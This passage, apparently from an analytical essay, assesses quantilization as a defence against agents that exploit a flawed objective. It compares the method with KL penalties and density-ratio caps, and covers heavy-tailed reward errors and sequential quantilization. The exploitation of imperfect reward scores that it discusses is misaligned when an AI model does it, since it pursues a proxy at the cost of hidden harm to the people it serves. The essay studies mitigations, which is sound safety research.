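None of the earlier entries covers an agent that chooses by a score when that score omits an unknown, non-negative harm. But someone who had posed this problem and knew the Neyman–Pearson lemma and the privacy definition could probably have derived Taylor's theorems in an afternoon.

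### The case for a contribution

Defenders of quantilization mostly say that the achievement was posing the problem, but one commenter on LessWrong thinks the optimality theorem was the important part of Taylor's work. Developers who use a KL penalty already follow the general advice to stay close to a safe policy. The theorem adds a reason to prefer one way of staying close when the designer knows almost nothing about the true cost.

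The same commenter points out that best-of-n and an ideal KL-regularized policy are optimal by other criteria, which weakens the defense somewhat. For nearly any measure of distance, some policy gets the highest score for a given distance, so optimality alone is no reason to prefer one rule over another. The theorem is informative because it shows which distance to limit, given what the designer knows.

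Carey makes a similar defense, but against rival methods. According to Carey, quantilization was the first formal proposal for dealing with agents that exploit a flawed objective. Earlier methods that combined imitation with reinforcement learning were designed for other problems and have no cost bound. Carey has also suggested that the idea got little attention because researchers weren't clear which formal problem it solves that other algorithms don't. The robust reward problem was meant to clarify this, and it also revealed cases where quantilization isn't the best choice.

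The KL penalty's guarantee relies on a stronger assumption about hidden costs than quantilization's does. One writer on an AI safety forum nonetheless calls the KL penalty a more mathematically elegant version of quantilization. It is easier to calculate with and to estimate from samples, but neater formulas don't give a designer a reason to accept the stronger assumption.

A new use of known mathematics can be a theoretical advance, contrary to the skeptic's general principle. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes priced stock options by reducing the problem to the equation for the flow of heat, which physicists had known for a century and a half. They contributed an argument about trading that made the equation apply, and anyone could compare the resulting price with the market. Quantilization falls short of this example in one way, because its formula needs the average hidden cost under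 γ, which nobody has measured for an ambitious task.

### Theorem, assumption, advice and prediction

Much of the disagreement about whether quantilization adds something comes from treating that as a single question. A theory can contribute a theorem, a modeling assumption, advice to designers, or a prediction that later proves correct, and quantilization does much better on some of these than on others.

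Taylor's theorems are a modest combination of known results. The bound is a special case of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and the optimal policy under the cap comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The derivation of the cap from ignorance about the cost may be new in this form, but it is short, and privacy researchers would have recognized it.

The modeling assumption is more original. It is that whatever a utility function leaves out can be modeled as a non-negative cost, which the agent never estimates, and that ordinary human behavior is evidence that this cost is small on average. Both ideas have precedents, but combining them gave AI safety researchers a problem with a definite solution. Earlier discussion had mostly offered the intuition that an agent shouldn't try too hard. The assumption can be false, and often will be if ordinary actions have large effects, both good and bad,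 but a designer can at least examine it.

The advice to designers is to limit the largest density ratio instead of an average, and to measure it against the original trusted distribution. A developer who uses best-of-n can follow this advice by fixing n and not raising it as computing gets cheaper. The advice doesn't cover how to train a quantilizer, and an early reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a designer can't train a policy against every possible cost function, since nobody has access to the true one.

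That reader suggested considering only cost functions that a learning system could find, and training this system alongside the agent. In one version, the learning system is shown an action and may bet that it came from the agent rather than the base distribution. Suppose the two sources are equally likely, and a bet wins 1 if the action came from the agent and loses 10 if it came from the base distribution. The expected profit from betting on action a is half of P(a) − 10γ(a), so a bet is profitable only if the density ratio P(a)/γ(a) exceeds 10. Betting on plan D would earn about 0.02 per round against the KL-regularized trading agent with β = 2, which chooses that plan 5.3% of the time. An agent trained to leave no profitable bets would satisfy the cap.

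This would be much easier to build than an exact quantilizer because neither system has to compute a probability, but the guarantee is weaker. The second system can only bet on differences it has learned to recognize, and it may get very little practice with an action whose base probability is one in a billion. The bound would then cover only the harms associated with differences the system can recognize, which gives up part of what made Taylor's version attractive.

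### Whether heavy tails confirmed a prediction

Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a KL limit can fail completely when errors in the reward have heavy tails. This result is the best candidate for a successful prediction. Taylor's converse had already implied part of it in 2015, because a KL limit doesn't cap the density ratios of rare actions. Anyone who took Taylor's assumption seriously therefore had reason to distrust a KL limit before the 2024 proof.

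Calling this a confirmed prediction would be generous, however, because it follows from a theorem and could not have turned out false. Whether the errors of real reward models have heavy tails is an empirical question, and Taylor's theory does not predict the answer. In Kwa and colleagues' own tests, the scores of two open models mostly looked light-tailed.

Quantilization also doesn't deserve all the credit. Since 2002, reinforcement learning theorists had used the largest density ratio to describe how an average error can grow when a policy moves away from its training data, and their bounds give the same reason to distrust KL limits. The chi-squared method for training language models, which limits over-optimization better than a KL penalty in some settings, came from this line of research. Its guarantee depends on how well the training data cover a good policy. A researcher in 2015 who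 had read Kakade, Langford and Munos would have been about as well prepared as one who had read about quantilizers.

A real test would use measured harm. If a language model's harmful answers had unusually large density ratios compared with its harmless ones, a cap would be worth the lost performance. If the reference policy also gave most of the harmful answers fairly often, a cap would do little and the designer would need a better reference policy. Developers can compute these ratios for any answer a model produces. Carey's three games are the closest thing to a test so far, and their results didn't follow the theory.

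### What the agreement shows

At least five groups of researchers arrived at a cap on density ratios. Their agreement adds nothing to the mathematics, since one correct proof is enough. It also isn't independent support for quantilization, because all the results rest on the same inequality and would agree even if quantilization were useless.

Privacy researchers and reinforcement learning theorists each started from a practical problem in which an average is known under one distribution, the losses could be anywhere, and someone has to give a guarantee under another distribution. Both ended up using the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same outcome. This agreement makes it less likely that Taylor's focus on that ratio was an accident of how the problem was set up. But the safety of a quantilizer depends mostly on the premise that people's ordinary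 actions do little hidden harm on average, and the results from finance, statistics and privacy are not evidence for or against that premise.

The agreement also reflects duplicated effort. By 2002, financial mathematicians had worked out the greedy solution, the treatment of ties and the formula from which Carey's extension follows. AI safety researchers derived all three again between 2015 and 2019. This took little work, since the proofs are short. The greater loss may be that researchers discussing quantilizers didn't use tools that finance and control theory already had.

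Repeated decisions are one example. Taylor showed that quantilizing a whole series of games is much safer than quantilizing each game separately, but quantilizing the whole series seems to require ranking every possible series in advance. Chow and colleagues use a theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler that breaks a tail mean into steps. The agent tracks a level that starts at q and multiplies it after each step by the density ratio of what just happened.

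In Taylor's two-game example with q = 1/8, the agent chooses uniformly among pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to at least 1.5. To do this one game at a time, it draws the first number x between 0.5 and 1, with a density ratio of 8(x − 0.5). If x is 1, the ratio is 4, the level for the second game is 4/8 = 0.5, and the agent picks the second number from the top half. If x is 0.6, the ratio is 0.8, the level is 0.1, and it picks from the top tenth. Either way, the pair sums to at least 1.5, and no pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

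Chow and colleagues turned this kind of bookkeeping into an algorithm with proven error bounds and tested it by planning paths across a grid with thousands of states. A designer could adapt it to a quantilizer when all the randomness comes from the agent's own choices. It would need more work if the environment were also random, because an imagined adversary can change the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes, which an agent can't do.
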